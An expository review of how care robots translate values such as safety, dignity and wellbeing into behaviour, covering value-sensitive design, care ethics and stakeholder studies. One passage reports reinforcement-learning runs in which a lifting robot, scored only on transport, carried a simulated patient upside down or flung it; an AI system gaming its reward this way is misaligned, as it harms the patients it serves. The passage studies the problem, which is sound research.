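# How care robots turn patient-centred values into behaviour in different clinical settings

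## Care robots and the values expected of them

A care robot works in a hospital, care home or private home, where it assists, monitors, treats or keeps company with people who need care, or helps those who look after them. These machines have little in common mechanically. One is a cabinet on wheels that carries blood samples, another is a bed that turns its occupant during the night, and another is a pair of arms meant to lift an adult. Research on care robots goes back to the 1980s, and much of it has started from what the machine can do. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 projects that ran between 2008 and 2021 and found a strong focus on the robots' functions, with only limited attention to design and ethics. Hospitals and care homes describe what they want in terms of the patient, who should be safe, keep their dignity, be satisfied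 and feel well. These are values, meaning things people consider important in care, and they don't specify how a robot should move.

### What care robots do, and what is in use in late 2026

As a rough rule, robots are further from routine use in tasks that bring them closer to the patient's body. Robots that carry supplies do not need to touch patients, and they sell in large numbers. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold worldwide in 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. The count is based on a sample of 238 suppliers and covers every sector, so it is better evidence of the direction of the market than of robot use on hospital wards.

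The Texas company Diligent Robotics has one of the largest fleets of hospital robots. Its robot, Moxi, is a wheeled delivery robot with an arm. When Serve Robotics (2026) agreed to buy Diligent in January, it said the fleet had nearly 100 robots in over 25 hospital facilities and had made more than 1.25 million deliveries. Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out a second version in August. Its chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said that the first version often had to move conservatively around the people, doors and carts in hospital corridors, and that the new one can move with more confidence and no loss of safety. All of this comes from the companies themselves. The trade outlet PYMNTS reported that on 30 September NEURA Robotics launched a robot that moves empty beds and is projected to save more than 1,300 staff hours a year. It also gave an example of the walking that delivery robots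 are meant to replace. A medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre used to carry specimens to the laboratory 10 to 15 times a day, which took her at least 90 minutes.

Lifting a person is much harder. Between 2006 and 2015, three Japanese humanoids moved people from bed to chair, with a caregiver standing by to help, for example by lifting the legs. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid, AIREC, that picked up a medical mannequin 155 cm tall and weighing 15 kg from a hospital bed and set it down in a wheelchair without human intervention. Replaying the same movements did not always give the same outcome, and some attempts failed. Holding a 50 kg adult half a metre away would require about 375 newton-metres of torque from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's are rated at 220. Stronger motors exist, but the researchers regard safety as the more fundamental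 barrier, because there is no guarantee that a neural network controlling movement will act safely when the situation changes slightly.

Robots that help with dressing, washing and eating are mostly at the same stage. AIREC, a research machine, can help someone sit up or put on socks, according to *Az AI által fejlesztett robotok kulcsfontosságúak lehetnek* (Magyar Hírlap, 2025), a Hungarian version of a Reuters report. Single-purpose devices may reach patients sooner. *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a showcase in Seoul with a portable feeding unit, a capsule-style shower chair for bedridden patients, a machine that processes excretion and a bed that shifts its occupant to prevent pressure sores. South Korea's National Rehabilitation Center plans more field tests.

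Monitoring devices check for falls, restlessness or changes in vital signs. Some are barely robots, but they raise the same questions about values. According to Magyar Hírlap, care homes in Japan put sleep sensors under residents' mattresses so that staff need to step in less often at night, but machines that change bedding or help residents move about are still prototypes.

Reminding robots prompt people to do what they can still do for themselves. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one in daily use. Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire with a brain injury and dementia, lives with a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that has a telescoping gripper and costs nearly $30,000. A university laboratory runs it with public research money. Several times a day it rolls out to remind him to eat, drink, exercise or take his medicine, and it prompts him to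 wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. His wife, who uses a motorised wheelchair, can now leave him at home while she buys groceries. The article covers a single household and is not a trial.

A telepresence robot is a screen and camera on a wheeled base that a relative or clinician steers remotely. Four of the projects that Khaksar and colleagues reviewed used one model, Giraff. Companion robots, which include robot pets, talk, play or respond to touch. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, describes a Shenzhen nursing home where robots recite poems, play Chinese chess and lead tai chi; the home says it began introducing robots in 2019. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that hospitals and care homes in France are testing conversational robots for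 people with the disease.

Humanoid robots get most of the publicity but do little of the care. A Nagoya hospital tried out a wheeled humanoid, the D1, at the end of August 2026. Infobae's *Japón planea operar 10 millones de robots con IA en 2040* (2026) reported that it guided visitors and cleared tables in the dining room. Each of its arms can lift 5 kg. The International Federation of Robotics notes that most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a remote human operator. AP points out that in a home, the robot could also trip and fall near somebody who cannot get out of its way.

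### What the values mean

In value-sensitive design, which brings moral questions into engineering from the start, a value is what a person or group considers important in life. Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, add that a value is more than a preference. A patient may simply prefer a blue robot, but if she does not want it in the room while she undresses, she is appealing to something that others ought to respect whether or not they share her feelings.

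In clinical settings, safety means freedom from preventable harm. For a robot, this covers both harm it causes, such as colliding with or dropping a patient, and harm it is meant to prevent, such as a missed dose. Keeping a robot still would reduce the first kind of harm but would not prevent the second.

Dignity is the worth a person has regardless of illness or dependence. Carers respect it, or fail to, in how they handle and speak to patients and expose their bodies. Dignity can conflict with safety. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers associated robots that help patients into bed with dignified care, because this help can spare patients from feeling exposed or dependent in front of others, but they also saw the robots as a new source of physical risk.

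Satisfaction is how patients judge their care against what they expected, so low expectations can produce high scores. Hospitals usually measure it by questionnaire, which leaves out people who cannot fill in the form. Answers also depend on who is asked. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents found it crucial that a robot ask how they are and respond to their mood, while only caregivers and therapists mentioned efficiency.

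Psychological wellbeing is how a person feels and copes over time, and includes mood, anxiety, loneliness and a sense of purpose. It can differ from satisfaction, since a patient may enjoy a talking robot but grow lonelier because visitors come less often. In dementia research, many participants cannot report on their own state, so observers often record agitation instead, meaning restless, distressed or aggressive behaviour.

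Two further values, autonomy and privacy, conflict with these four more often than any others. Autonomy is a person's power to decide for themselves and to act on the decision. Privacy is control over who sees, hears or stores information about one's body, room and habits. A sensor under the mattress reduces privacy somewhat to improve safety, and a robot that urges a tired man to exercise limits his autonomy a little to benefit his health. Whether such a compromise is fair depends a good deal on who can switch the device off. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) recommends that users and caregivers control the robot's sensing and privacy settings.

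Much of modern nursing groups these values under the name "person-centred care", which means care that starts from the individual's history, habits, relationships and wishes and treats the diagnosis as one fact among many. In dementia care, this idea owes most to the British psychologist Tom Kitwood. His *Dementia Reconsidered* (1997) argued that people with dementia suffer from how others treat them as well as from damage to the brain, for instance when carers hurry them or talk as if they were not there. What each value requires of a robot therefore depends partly on the person. The routine on the Marquises' wall is a modest example, because it is based on what one man forgets.

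### From a value to a behaviour

Suppose that a robot must wake a patient at six in the morning for an antibiotic. Safety gives rise to a norm, a statement of what a value requires in a particular situation: the patient should get the dose on time. Dignity and wellbeing give rise to others, such as "do not startle a sleeping person" and "do not touch anyone without warning". An engineer must then translate these norms into design requirements, which are properties of the robot that someone can check. For example, the robot might have to stop a metre from the bed, raise a dim light, speak the patient's name at conversational volume, wait thirty seconds, try once more and then call a nurse. Behaviour, which is what then happens in the room, can go wrong even if the robot meets every requirement, for instance because the patient has taken out her hearing aids for the night.

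The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy is a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Umbrello and colleagues explain that designers can read it in either direction. From top to bottom, each layer specifies the one above it for a particular context, but does not follow from it by logic alone. Another hospital could start from the same concern for safety and decide that a patient who has slept badly for three nights should sleep on, if the medicine can wait an hour. From bottom to top, each layer is explained by the one above it. For example, the robot stops a metre away to avoid startling the patient, and it avoids startling her to protect her wellbeing. The diagram does not specify which values belong at the top. Aimee van Wynsberghe's care-centred value-sensitive design tries to identify them using the ethics of care.

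Miller and colleagues came across the effect of a missing norm while training AIREC in simulation. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out movements and learns to favour those that score higher. In a comparison version, the score rewarded the robot for bringing its hands to the simulated patient and the patient to the wheelchair, however the patient travelled. On the longer of two routes, only one of the five training runs succeeded. In the other four, the robot carried the body upside down by the ankles (one run), launched it into the air (two runs) or flipped it through a full circle (one run).

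The researchers then let the transport score count in full only while the robot's hands and lower arms stayed within about 0.3 metres of the patient's body. They also chose support points at the shoulders and thighs for comfort, and supplied a rough path for the body to follow. With these changes, the robot carried the patient in much the same way in every run. The 0.3-metre threshold is a design requirement that represents the norm of keeping the person in one's arms, which no human carer needs to be told.

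### Dementia and the capacity to decide

Person-centred care requires finding out what the patient wants, which dementia makes difficult. Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, language, judgement or other mental abilities, severe enough to interfere with daily life. Several diseases cause it, most often Alzheimer's disease, and it usually worsens over years. Early on, a person may manage most of the day with a few prompts, but later they may not recognise relatives or be able to say what hurts. Ability can also vary from hour to hour. Preferences and feelings often outlast the memory of events.

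The stage of a user's dementia affects how much a robot can require of them. Participants in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* said that people in the early stages engage well with simple, familiar devices such as tablets and memory clocks, but that the ability to learn new technology declines as the disease progresses. A robot introduced late may therefore never become familiar to its user.

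Decision-making capacity is a person's ability, judged for one decision at one time, to understand, weigh and communicate a choice. A woman with moderate dementia may be able to choose between a bath and a shower but unable to weigh the risks of an operation. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires carers to presume capacity until they have grounds to think otherwise, and an unwise choice does not by itself prove that a person lacks it. When a person lacks capacity, others decide in that person's best interests and must consider that person's past and present wishes. A proxy, who may be a relative, carer or legal representative, often speaks for the patient.

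The Marquises' robot asks Brian whether he wants to exercise now and requests a yes or a no. His "yes" is probably enough permission for a few minutes of exercise. It would count for much less if the question were whether a laboratory may keep video of him at home, and a person has to judge whether he understands what he is agreeing to.

### Four settings

Patients' needs and their ability to make decisions vary with the clinical setting. Patients usually spend days on an acute ward, being treated for sudden illness or injury or recovering from surgery. They need close observation and medicines on time from staff who have only just met them. Most can make their own decisions, but pain, drugs or delirium (sudden confusion) can take away that ability for hours or days.

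A rehabilitation unit treats people recovering from conditions such as a stroke or a broken hip. They need practice at least as much as protection, so a robot that does too much for them slows their recovery. They can usually set their own goals, although a stroke may leave someone able to understand fully but unable to express themselves.

Patients on a dementia ward need calm, routine and help from people who can recognise distress that patients can't put into words. Their capacity to make decisions is uneven, and many can still choose their food, clothes or company long after they have lost the ability to decide where to live. Care home residents stay for months or years, and some have dementia while others have entirely clear minds. Because the care home is where they live, their habits and privacy have a stronger claim to respect than they would in a hospital.

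A robot told to keep patients safe has no single right response when a man gets out of bed at two in the morning. If he had hip surgery that afternoon, it should ask him to sit down and call a nurse. In the rehabilitation unit two weeks later, it might do better to light the way and stay beside him, since weeks in bed would weaken him further. Staff on a dementia ward often take safety to mean preventing wandering (walking that looks aimless or risky to others), but a robot that blocks his path may frighten him into a struggle. In a care home, he may be going to make tea, and the robot may have no reason to intervene.

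Wellbeing also calls for different behaviour in different settings. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* reports that carers of people with dementia often deliberately leave a moment of disorientation uncorrected, and advises that a robot should not treat every such moment as a problem to fix. If a woman at home has believed for months that it is 1985, saying nothing may well be the kind response. If a patient on an acute ward starts to believe it overnight, the confusion may be the first sign of an infection, and a robot that says nothing delays her treatment.

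## Deriving design requirements from care values

Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing value-sensitive design in the 1980s while studying how people use computers. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) groups it with several later approaches, all of which assume that technology is not neutral. For example, a remote-controlled hoist draws the nurse's eyes to the remote, regardless of the ward's policy on talking to patients.

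Designers who follow the method go back and forth between three kinds of investigation, as *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology* explains. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom the technology will affect and what the relevant values mean for those people. In the empirical investigation, they observe and question them to learn how they understand the values in practice and where the values compete. In the technical investigation, they examine which properties of the machine support a value and which hinder it.

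For a lifting robot, conceptual work would include asking what dignity means for someone hanging in a sling. It would also cover people who never touch the robot, such as the patient in the next bed, because value-sensitive design takes account of these "indirect stakeholders". Empirical work would mean watching lifts on the ward and talking to those involved. Technical work might show that an arm strong enough for the job blocks the nurse's view of the patient's face.

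Deriving requirements from values leaves open which values belong in the design. People can consider something important that has no moral value. Van de Poel's example is the wish to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age. In lecture slides also titled *Design for values*, Van de Poel considers five possible sources of values, including designers, stakeholders, moral theory and official lists such as the one from the European Union's expert group on AI, and finds each insufficient alone. Stakeholders disagree and may overlook something, and philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory.

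### The care-centred method

Van Wynsberghe's care-centred value-sensitive design (CCVSD) takes its values from one moral theory, the ethics of care. In *Designing Robots for Care*, Van Wynsberghe (2012) argued that robots that enter the nurse-patient relationship need close ethical study, because patients are vulnerable then and no international standards covered the robots. Critics had complained that value-sensitive design gives no grounds for choosing some values over others. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, Van Wynsberghe (2016) offers care ethics as those grounds, but concedes that a theory based on duties or consequences could also provide them. Care ethics already had a place in healthcare, and it starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities.

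The values come from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who described care as a process with four phases and attached a moral quality to each. Someone notices a need (attentiveness), takes it on (responsibility) and does the work (competence). The person receiving the care then shows whether it met the need (responsiveness, which van Wynsberghe also calls reciprocity). If a patient has slid down in bed, an attentive nurse sees it before he complains, and a responsible one does not leave it to the next shift. A competent nurse moves him without dragging his skin over the sheet, and a responsive one notices him wince and asks where it hurts.

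Hospitals do not usually describe care in terms of Tronto's four qualities. In the undated slides *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, van Wynsberghe starts from a World Health Organization list that includes patient safety, patient satisfaction, human dignity and psychological wellbeing, and claims that Tronto's qualities include or parallel all of them. This is easy to accept for safety, since lifting a patient competently includes preventing falls. Satisfaction fits less well, because patients with low expectations may be satisfied with care that is inattentive by Tronto's standards.

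To study a robot, the researcher describes five components:

- the context, such as a particular hospital ward, a nursing home or a private home
- the practice, such as lifting, bathing or feeding
- the actors involved
- the type of robot, according to whether it assists, enables or replaces someone
- the way the four moral qualities appear in the practice

Context comes first because it changes both what a value means and how it ranks against others. On a shared ward, privacy means drawing the curtain round the bed before bathing a patient, as a nurse does in van Wynsberghe's slides. At home, privacy may depend on who else has a key. Similarly, a competent lift spares the patient effort on the day after an operation, but in a rehabilitation unit it lets him do as much of the work as he can. Van Wynsberghe ranks trust between patient and carer very high in hospitals and nursing homes, where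 later care depends on it. Someone who lives alone and wants to get up without waiting for a visitor may rank independence above trust.

The procedure has six steps. The researcher first observes the practice without the robot, then analyses which values appear in it and who is responsible for what. Van Wynsberghe insists on describing the practice as it happens, faults included, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a robot would improve it. In step three, the researcher describes the robot's abilities and appearance. In step four, the researcher describes the same practice with the robot in it, relying on the robot's intended use if observation isn't possible. The last two steps are to compare the two accounts and make recommendations about design, implementation or policy. A team with a new prototype can repeat steps three to six. Early in a project, the results may change how much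 the robot does on its own, but later there may be room only for small adjustments.

Van Wynsberghe's method is difficult to use in some clinical settings because it is limited to care practices, in which the carer responds to a need and the person receiving care takes part intentionally. By this definition, a cow that walks to a milking robot takes part in a reciprocal interaction, but a patient in a coma or a baby who stops crying when fed does not. Van Wynsberghe says that such people need and deserve care, but a strict reading would still exclude a robot that turns comatose patients, and perhaps one that washes people with advanced dementia, from a method intended for healthcare. It seems better to treat a flinch or a relaxed hand as a response that the carer or robot must take into account.

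### Lifting a patient, value by value

The slides apply the method to lifting in a nursing home. Van Wynsberghe counts the resident, the carer, the bed, the mechanical lift and the curtain among the actors. The existing practice already has faults, because the nurse watches the remote control while working the lift, and the resident rises too high for the two of them to make eye contact. Van Wynsberghe compares this practice with using two robots. RI-MAN, from Japan's Riken institute, lifts people autonomously. HAL, made by Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that takes part of the load while its wearer, here the carer, controls it.

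A nurse using a mechanical lift may already be attending to the machine rather than the resident. RI-MAN takes over attentiveness entirely, so the resident has no human touch or eye contact during the lift. HAL leaves attentiveness to the carer and resident, since the carer still holds the resident.

Responsibility involves trust. A resident trusts the mechanical lift because she trusts the nurse who uses it and the institution that provides it. With RI-MAN, she has to trust the robot, and van Wynsberghe asks whether she will still trust her human carers afterwards. That trust matters because a patient who trusts her carers is more likely to be honest about her symptoms and take her medicine. When the carer wears HAL, the carer and the machine share the responsibility.

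The mechanical lift is competent only in a narrow sense, because it can control angle, speed and duration but has no social skill. With HAL, the nurse masters the technology, which does part of the lifting. RI-MAN would need to be competent at the whole task.

Reciprocity requires perceiving how the resident is responding to being lifted and when the lift is complete. The mechanical lift cannot do this, so the nurse does. RI-MAN would have to do it alone, whereas with HAL, the carer and the resident again do it.

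Van Wynsberghe concludes that the HAL exoskeleton is ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, and suggests that RI-MAN might have a place in the home. A robot that the carer steers by hand would probably be judged similarly to HAL, provided that she did not have to watch the controls. However, the comparison is based on intended uses, not observed lifts. Even the Japanese lifting humanoids had a caregiver standing by, so a robot that takes over all four qualities is an extreme case. Setup time also matters, because a carer who has to get eight residents up before breakfast may not use an exoskeleton that takes too long to put on.

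### A value hierarchy for a lifting robot

An engineer can't test a recommendation to "preserve attentiveness", but can use Van de Poel's value hierarchy to derive something testable from it. In his 2024 chapter, he distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which turns it into norms and requirements for a particular context.

How a value is defined affects the design requirements derived from it, as privacy shows. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy: keeping information secret, controlling who receives it, and sharing it only in ways appropriate to the social setting. Suppose a lifting robot needs a camera. If privacy means secrecy, the robot should store no images, or use a sensor that cannot show a face. If it means control, the patient needs a way to agree, refuse and change her mind. If it means appropriate sharing,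 the nurse may see the images, but the manufacturer's marketing department may not. Each design protects privacy in one sense, but supporters of another conception would think it addresses the wrong problem.

A small hierarchy for lifting in a nursing home could look like this, with figures that serve only as illustrations:

| Value | Norm | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The carer can watch the resident's face throughout the lift | The resident's head stays below the carer's eye level; the carer can steer without looking at a screen |
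| Competence, including safety | The resident does not slip or feel a jolt | The robot supports the shoulders and thighs; it moves no faster than 0.2 metres per second |
| Responsiveness | The resident can halt the lift | The robot pauses 10 cm above the mattress until the carer continues; the word "stop" or a cry halts it |

Designers can check the table from right to left by asking what purpose each item serves. The robot pauses above the mattress so that the resident can halt the lift, and her ability to halt it serves responsiveness. If designers can't find a purpose for an item, it may be there only out of habit. Asking can also reveal a value that nobody had stated. For example, if the robot pauses mainly to recalibrate its sensors, the pause serves competence, and the resident may still have no real chance to object.

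Each step from left to right in the table requires a judgement. The idea of competence does not imply a speed of 0.2 metres per second. A slower lift might be gentler, but it would also leave a frightened person in the air for longer. Van de Poel's slides therefore add a test of adequacy, which is whether meeting the requirements would count as respecting the value. A robot that halted only for the spoken word "stop" would fail this test with a resident who has lost her speech, even if it met every requirement. This is why the table includes a cry as a signal to stop, and with some residents a stiffening body should count as well.

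A precise design requirement can still be inadequate. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts a lecture in which van de Poel used the example of housing for hens. The value was animal welfare, the norm was enough living space, and the requirements included at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, which is less than a sheet of A4 paper. The post questions whether a different conception of welfare would have led to different norms, and proposes adding conceptualisation to the hierarchy as a separate level. Van de Poel suggested that the hierarchy can also be used to find out where people disagree. For example, a nurse and a physiotherapist who argue about how fast a robot should lift a patient may agree on the norm, or they may discover that one of them understands competence as sparing the patient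 effort and the other as encouraging it.

An audience member asked whether it would be better not to design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel acknowledged that the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it. The table above likewise assumes that a robot should do the lifting.

### Whether a robot should do it at all

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) propose a nature-of-activities approach, which comes from a debate about technologies that enhance human performance, for instance in sport. The point of a goal-directed activity is a result outside the activity itself, as when a surgeon operates to restore a patient's health. The point of a practice-oriented activity, such as running a race, lies largely in doing it, so a runner who took a taxi round the track would defeat the purpose despite reaching the finish.

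Most activities have both goal-directed and practice-oriented parts, so the approach requires a detailed description of which parts are which. A robot may take over a goal-directed part as long as it does not also take on a role or responsibility that belongs to the practice-oriented part.

The clearest case is urine collection on a children's cancer ward, where staff test samples for toxins from chemotherapy. The toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Collecting the sample can embarrass the child and harms the nurse. She does not need to handle urine to be attentive, and these portions of the task can be physically separated. *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* (Van Wynsberghe, 2013) proposed a robot for this task, the "wee-bot". It would drive to the room by itself but need a nurse to confirm her presence before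 it entered the bathroom. It would then take the sample from the toilet or waste bin, without attaching anything to the child's body, and return to the nurse. She would confirm her presence again and decide whether the robot should analyse the sample or carry it to the laboratory.

This design requires the nurse to be present for the sake of attentiveness and responsibility. A hospital would be more tempted to remove this requirement than any other, because the wee-bot reduces the nurse's exposure to toxins but saves little of her time if she has to wait by the door. A manager who bought it to relieve a staff shortage might well ask for a version that works without her.

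The portions of lifting cannot be separated in this way. While moving a patient, a nurse can assess his neurological and physical state, meet his eyes and earn his trust. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept that some people see being lifted simply as transport and would rather use a machine than depend on a carer, while others value the contact and would refuse a robot even if it were safer. They regard both descriptions as legitimate and would generally let the older person decide. This leaves more room for individual autonomy than the comparison of RI-MAN and HAL did. They present it as an extension of CCVSD, since care ethics has tended to play down autonomy.

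Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe allow the setting to limit the choice. At home, people should be able to decide for themselves what good care means. In a nursing home, staff with different duties work under shared rules and cannot comply with every preference. They also warn that economic pressure may lead institutions that have bought lifting robots to use them on everyone, so a real choice requires money and staff for those who refuse. The approach gives no clear answer for a resident who lacks the capacity to decide. A proxy or the staff would then have to choose how to describe lifting for her, and busy staff have a reason to see it as transport.

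### The carer's work, and attempts to use the method

Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin (2024), in *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, accept much of van Wynsberghe's analysis, including the point that carers and patients form a bond during a lift. They object that CCVSD pays too little attention to the carer as a paid worker. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term "emotional labour" for work in which employees must manage their feelings so that customers feel a certain way, with flight attendants as her main example. In care, this labour is part of doing the job well, and many carers find it the most rewarding part. One home aide said she stayed only for the satisfaction, since the job came with no money or benefits.

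Liedo and colleagues warn that if everyone assumes that carers, most of them women, work from the heart, employers can offer them poor conditions, and the carers' own satisfaction makes the exploitation harder to notice. Part of the problem is what Tronto calls "privileged irresponsibility", in which better-placed people can leave care to others without having to think about it. In 2013 she added a fifth phase to her scheme, "caring with", which concerns the fair sharing of care duties across society and the values of trust and solidarity. CCVSD uses only the first four phases.

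If a nursing home buys a lifting robot and then gives each carer more residents, the carers' backs benefit, but they have more frightened and grieving people to comfort in the same shift. Comparing a single lift with and without the robot would not reveal this extra work.

CCVSD partly answers this criticism. Its fifth step includes changes in the distribution of roles and responsibilities, and its recommendations can concern implementation and policy, so Liedo and colleagues go too far when they call it exclusively design-focused. Van Wynsberghe also holds that an evaluation should consider whether a robot helps or hinders someone in becoming a good caregiver. But none of the six steps directs the researcher to examine wages, staffing levels or shift patterns, and the 2015 paper's warning about economic pressure concerns patients' choices, so it is fair to demand a wider description of context.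 Whether robots make emotional labour more exploitative is a separate, empirical question, and the carers Liedo and colleagues quote were talking about ordinary care work.

More basically, it is unclear whether anyone uses the method. Twelve years after van Wynsberghe proposed it, Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024), in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, knew of no empirical study that had followed it. Other researchers had extended the framework, for example by adding touch, or cited it as related work. Some extensions are theoretical. Schoenhofer, van Wynsberghe and Boykin (2019), in *Engaging Robots as Nursing Partners in Caring*, combined the framework with a theory of nursing, and Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, began their own account by critically examining it.

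Vetter and colleagues then tried the method themselves in Austria, in a care home and a home-visiting service. They accompanied carers on their rounds, interviewed them and turned the framework into a set of cards for discussions between carers and residents. Ten people took part, seven of them carers, and the workshops did not accommodate people with moderate or severe dementia. The researchers kept context, practice and actors but set aside Tronto's four values, because participants' own idea of good care might not match categories chosen in advance. One of the five resulting themes was carers' care for themselves, which is not among Tronto's four values and lends some support to Liedo and colleagues. The study ended with six short fictional scenes about imagined robots. Because there was no prototype to introduce into the practice and compare, it tested the first half of the method much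 more than the second.

In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a mechanical engineering thesis at Delft, Landuyt (2026) turned care-centred value-sensitive design (CCVSD) into working tools for engineers and tried them on a case about robot navigation. The engineers said the tools helped them turn tacit knowledge into a formal process. The thesis also reports evaluations with 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers, in which the same robot behaviour drew different value judgements in different care settings.

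## Finding out what patients, families and staff mean by a value

Designers have to ask the people in a particular care setting what a value means there. Most use methods from social research. An interview lets one person explain their reasons at length. In a focus group, several people react to each other as well as to the researcher. In a card exercise, participants choose from printed values and defend their choice. A vignette is a short story about an invented patient and robot, which gives people who have never encountered a care robot a specific case to discuss.

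### Cards in a Swiss nursing home

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* combines interviews, cards and focus groups. It concerns a robot whose only job is to find residents who have a therapy appointment, remind them and walk them there. Five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders took part, all at one Swiss nursing home.

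Interviewers went through the job stage by stage. They asked what mattered when a person did it and what would matter if the robot did. Then they presented 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and asked which three mattered most at that stage. Because the open questions came first, people could bring up values that weren't on the cards. The researchers identified eight of these, including efficiency, collaboration with staff, and individuality (attention to a resident's own needs and preferences).

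Competence came up most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, with autonomy well down the list. How often a value came up does not show how important it was. Autonomy mattered mainly when a resident refused to go to therapy, and every group then agreed that the resident's decision should stand.

Cards also fix a definition in advance. The privacy card referred to a legally protected personal living environment, but residents talked about how the robot should come through the door. One was content for it to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. An engineer could build either behaviour but could not tell from the card which one to build.

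### Four stories about a robot at home

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The groups were part of ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a robot companion for older people living alone. Older people, informal carers (such as relatives and friends) and paid carers met in separate groups and discussed four stories.

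In one story, Marie, who is 78, has leg ulcers and needs to move about to heal them. Her robot suggests several times a day that she walk to the window with it. She is afraid of falling, so she ignores it, has it fetch her drinks and tells the nurse she is moving more. Frank, 89, doesn't want the robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum, although his daughter worries that he has only one friend left. Nina's robot responds negatively when she is rude. Louis often falls but will not let his robot alert his family, who would also like to limit his online gambling.

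Draper and Sorell had proposed six values for such robots: autonomy, safety, enablement (regaining abilities), independence, privacy and social connectedness. They had argued that autonomy should override the rest, and wanted to know whether people who had not seen their framework would agree. Participants mostly did, except where there was a risk of serious harm. In every group, the predominant feeling was that the robot should summon help after a bad fall, even if Louis objected. Participants would let him choose whom it called and, within limits, how long it waited for him to get up (one Dutch carer suggested ten minutes).

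Participants often reasoned from the robot's role, which changed with the situation. They thought it should do as it was told when they saw it as a servant, but that it should not help Louis gamble when they saw it as an extension of the nurse. One participant compared such help to a visiting nurse suggesting a game of poker. Designers who ask only what a robot should do may get conflicting answers because people have different roles in mind.

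Older people tended to look for compromises to settle the disputes, while informal carers relied on persuasion and paid carers spoke of negotiation. Many doubted that a robot could do any of this. It can repeat a request without getting tired, but that might wear Marie down. Some worried that if the robot tried to make her walk by refusing to fetch her water, she could become dehydrated.

### Starting from people's experience of care

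*Anwendung nutzerzentrierter Ansätze bei der Entwicklung sensorbasierter Assistenzsysteme für Menschen mit Gedächtnisstörungen* (Köhler, 2024), a dissertation from Rostock, Germany, brings together three studies of digital aids for people with dementia. Of the 57 participants, 26 had dementia. The devices were mostly navigation aids and sensor systems, so the results apply only indirectly to care robots.

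The study of values covered hospitals and nursing homes. Researchers interviewed ten people with cognitive impairment, ten relatives and ten health professionals about daily routines, the help people needed and the problems that arose on admission. They inferred 44 values from the answers, grouped them under 18 headings and arranged them in a network of supporting and conflicting relationships.

Caring and empathy had the most connections to other values, and some of these were conflicts. Carers who protect someone too much reduce that person's autonomy. One woman lied to her husband to spare him, telling him that his nursing home was a rehabilitation clinic. An occupational therapist said that one or two residents took up most of her attention, which was unfair to the others. These conflicts all arose without any new technology.

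The researchers then devised four uses for assistive technology, such as a smartwatch that guides someone to the toilet at night and informs a nurse. Together, they served 14 of the 18 values. Caring and empathy, which is much harder to turn into a function than safety, was among those left out, even though it was at the centre of the network.

For the navigation study, researchers interviewed 14 people with mild to moderate dementia, and 12 were interested in trying a navigation aid. Four feared stigma and wanted something inconspicuous, so the dissertation recommends basing the aid on an ordinary phone or watch. A designer thinking only about safety might have made it large and bright.

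Köhler, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics, design, and implementation criteria of digital assistive technologies*, held discussions with 13 people, two of whom had dementia. Participants wondered whether assistive devices protect the person with dementia or the caregiver. They thought users should be able to refuse help even if this made them somewhat less safe, but asked whether the user or the device itself would then switch the device off. They also questioned whether robots should touch people and, if so, how often and where.

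One of the participants' points applies directly to the Swiss therapy robot. They thought that accompanying someone to an appointment matters more than getting them there on time, because a caregiver can talk to the person and notice how they are. Participants would accept technology only if the time it saved went into personal contact.

### Where patients, relatives and staff disagree

People can disagree about an alarm because they have different attitudes to old age. In *Misalignments of values and preferences*, Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu (2025) reanalysed interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland. They related participants' reasons for accepting or rejecting home-care technologies to their outlook on care, decline and death. Some participants welcomed the added safety and reassurance, while others saw alerts as a burden and the resulting interventions as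 unnecessary.

Tian and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the values of the carer and the older person may lead to dissatisfaction with care, and that technology may then fail to help. A more accurate fall sensor will not satisfy a woman who would rather risk dying at home than return to hospital. They recommend seeking arrangements in which the two sets of values align, within limits that keep care accessible. Their recommendation is based on the capabilities approach, which judges an arrangement by what people are actually able to do and be. Matching will be harder in a nursing home, where residents rarely choose who looks after them.

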